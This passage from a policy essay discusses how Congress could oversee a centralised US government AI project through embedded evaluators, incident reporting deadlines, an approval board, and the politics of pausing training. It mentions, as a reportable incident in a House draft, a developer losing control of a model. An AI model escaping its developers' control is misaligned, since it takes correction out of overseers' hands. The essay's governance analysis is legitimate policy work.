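Embedded evaluators could be especially useful in a small compartment. An evaluator whose career doesn't depend on the project has less to lose by reporting a problem. In the earlier example of three witnesses, adding an evaluator with an 80% chance of reporting would raise the chance of at least one report from 48.8% to about 90% (1 − 0.8³ × 0.2), if all four decide independently.

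In a government project, though, evaluators from the Commerce Department and the researchers they watched would both ultimately work for the president. The project might also control the evaluators' access to its compartments. Congress could reduce these problems by employing some evaluators itself, perhaps through GAO, and by requiring the project to tell the intelligence committees whenever it refuses an evaluator access.

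Automatic reports to Congress would be slower, but no employee would have to file a complaint. A June 2026 House draft would give companies 15 days to tell the Commerce Department's AI testing center about a serious incident, such as losing control of a model, and 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency if people were in imminent danger (ArentFox Schiff, *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*). Either deadline is too long for a report to stop a training run in time. But if a project had to report every halt that lasted more than a day, Congress could see whether managers kept overruling their staff, and could cut the project's funding.

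An independent safety agency could act sooner if it had the power to withhold approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a weaker arrangement, in which the Commerce Department's center must evaluate a model before release but can't block it. If the center misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would have little effect. By contrast, the project would have to wait for Hastings-Woodhouse's board to decide. That is safer, but it would give officials a reason to weaken the board if it worked slowly.

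### Would a single project find it easier to pause?

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single government project could hold to one standard for pausing because it would have no American competitors. She contrasts this with Anthropic's safety policy at the time, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

Suppose each of five competing companies had a 70% chance of agreeing to pause after the same alarming discovery. If they decided independently, the chance that all five would pause would be about 17% (0.7^5), compared with 70% for a single project equally willing to pause. The gap would be smaller if companies were more willing to pause when their competitors did, as they might be. But if the single project made the wrong decision, no other American developer would be taking a more cautious approach.

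A single project would still be competing with other countries. Several scientists on the Manhattan Project later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse wants better intelligence on China partly for this reason. If the project had to stop for a long time, she would have the government tell China, share evidence of the danger if possible, and seek a treaty. China might agree to stop too, or it might use the time to catch up.

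Harris and Harris think the United States can succeed only by keeping a substantial lead, which would also give researchers more time to learn how to control the technology. If they are right, the project could most easily take a long pause while it was well ahead. The manager would have a stronger argument for restarting as the lead shrank, even if the model was just as dangerous.
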